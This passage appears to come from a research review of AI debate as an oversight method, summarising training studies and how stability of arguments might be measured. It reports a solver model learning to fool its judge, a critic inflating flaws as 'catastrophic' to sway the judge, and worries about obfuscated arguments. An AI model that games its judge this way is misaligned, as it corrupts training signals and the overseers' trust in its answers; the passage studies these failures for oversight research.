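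Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models on the 2025 version of prover-estimator debate, using multiple-choice questions about passages that were often several thousand words long. They updated the estimator after every round of training and the prover after every fifth. With a 1-billion-parameter model in each role, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6 and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did not learn reliably either.

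Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that work in theory may not work in training. Their evidence is limited, because they used small models and short debates, and the prover's behaviour hardly changed during training. They tested stability only indirectly, by checking whether subclaims stayed relevant to the claims they were meant to support. The subclaims often drifted off topic, but this does not show whether small errors would have changed the verdict. They also did not measure obfuscation.

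A simpler kind of debate has produced better results. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* on Google DeepMind experiments in which one model solved competition mathematics problems, a second criticised the solutions, and a third judged them. Without the critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, whose approval kept rising while accuracy peaked early and then fell. With the critic, accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed there. Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's decisions and training on the correct answers. If those two methods had reached 60% and 80% accuracy, for example, debate would have reached 69%.

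The critic also tried to fool the judge, using capital letters and calling flaws catastrophic and irrefutable. Brown-Cohen and Kenton limited the length of its visible criticism because accuracy collapsed in preliminary runs without a limit. They did not measure stability. Solutions to mathematics problems usually depend on every step, so debate probably helped here with arguments that were fragile but short enough for the judge to read in full. That fits Barnes and Christiano's conclusion that a judge can trust arguments that are small or robust, but the experiments did not test long, fragile ones.

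*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a 2026 study of programming and logic tasks, compared debate with letting a model defend its own answer unopposed. Debate gave more accurate training rewards in three of five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge. This result does not show whether the arguments were stable. Arcadia Alignment, a group that also studies debate training, worries that on hard-to-verify questions, models will become more compelling faster than they become more accurate.

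Researchers could measure stability directly by recording each argument's subclaims and aggregation rule, calculating ρ at the claimed answers, and testing whether small changes to the probabilities reverse the verdict. Irving said in the 2025 discussion that most oversight experiments since the original debate paper had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes recommended using well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and testing whether they reach the correct answer very reliably instead of just slightly more often than a baseline.
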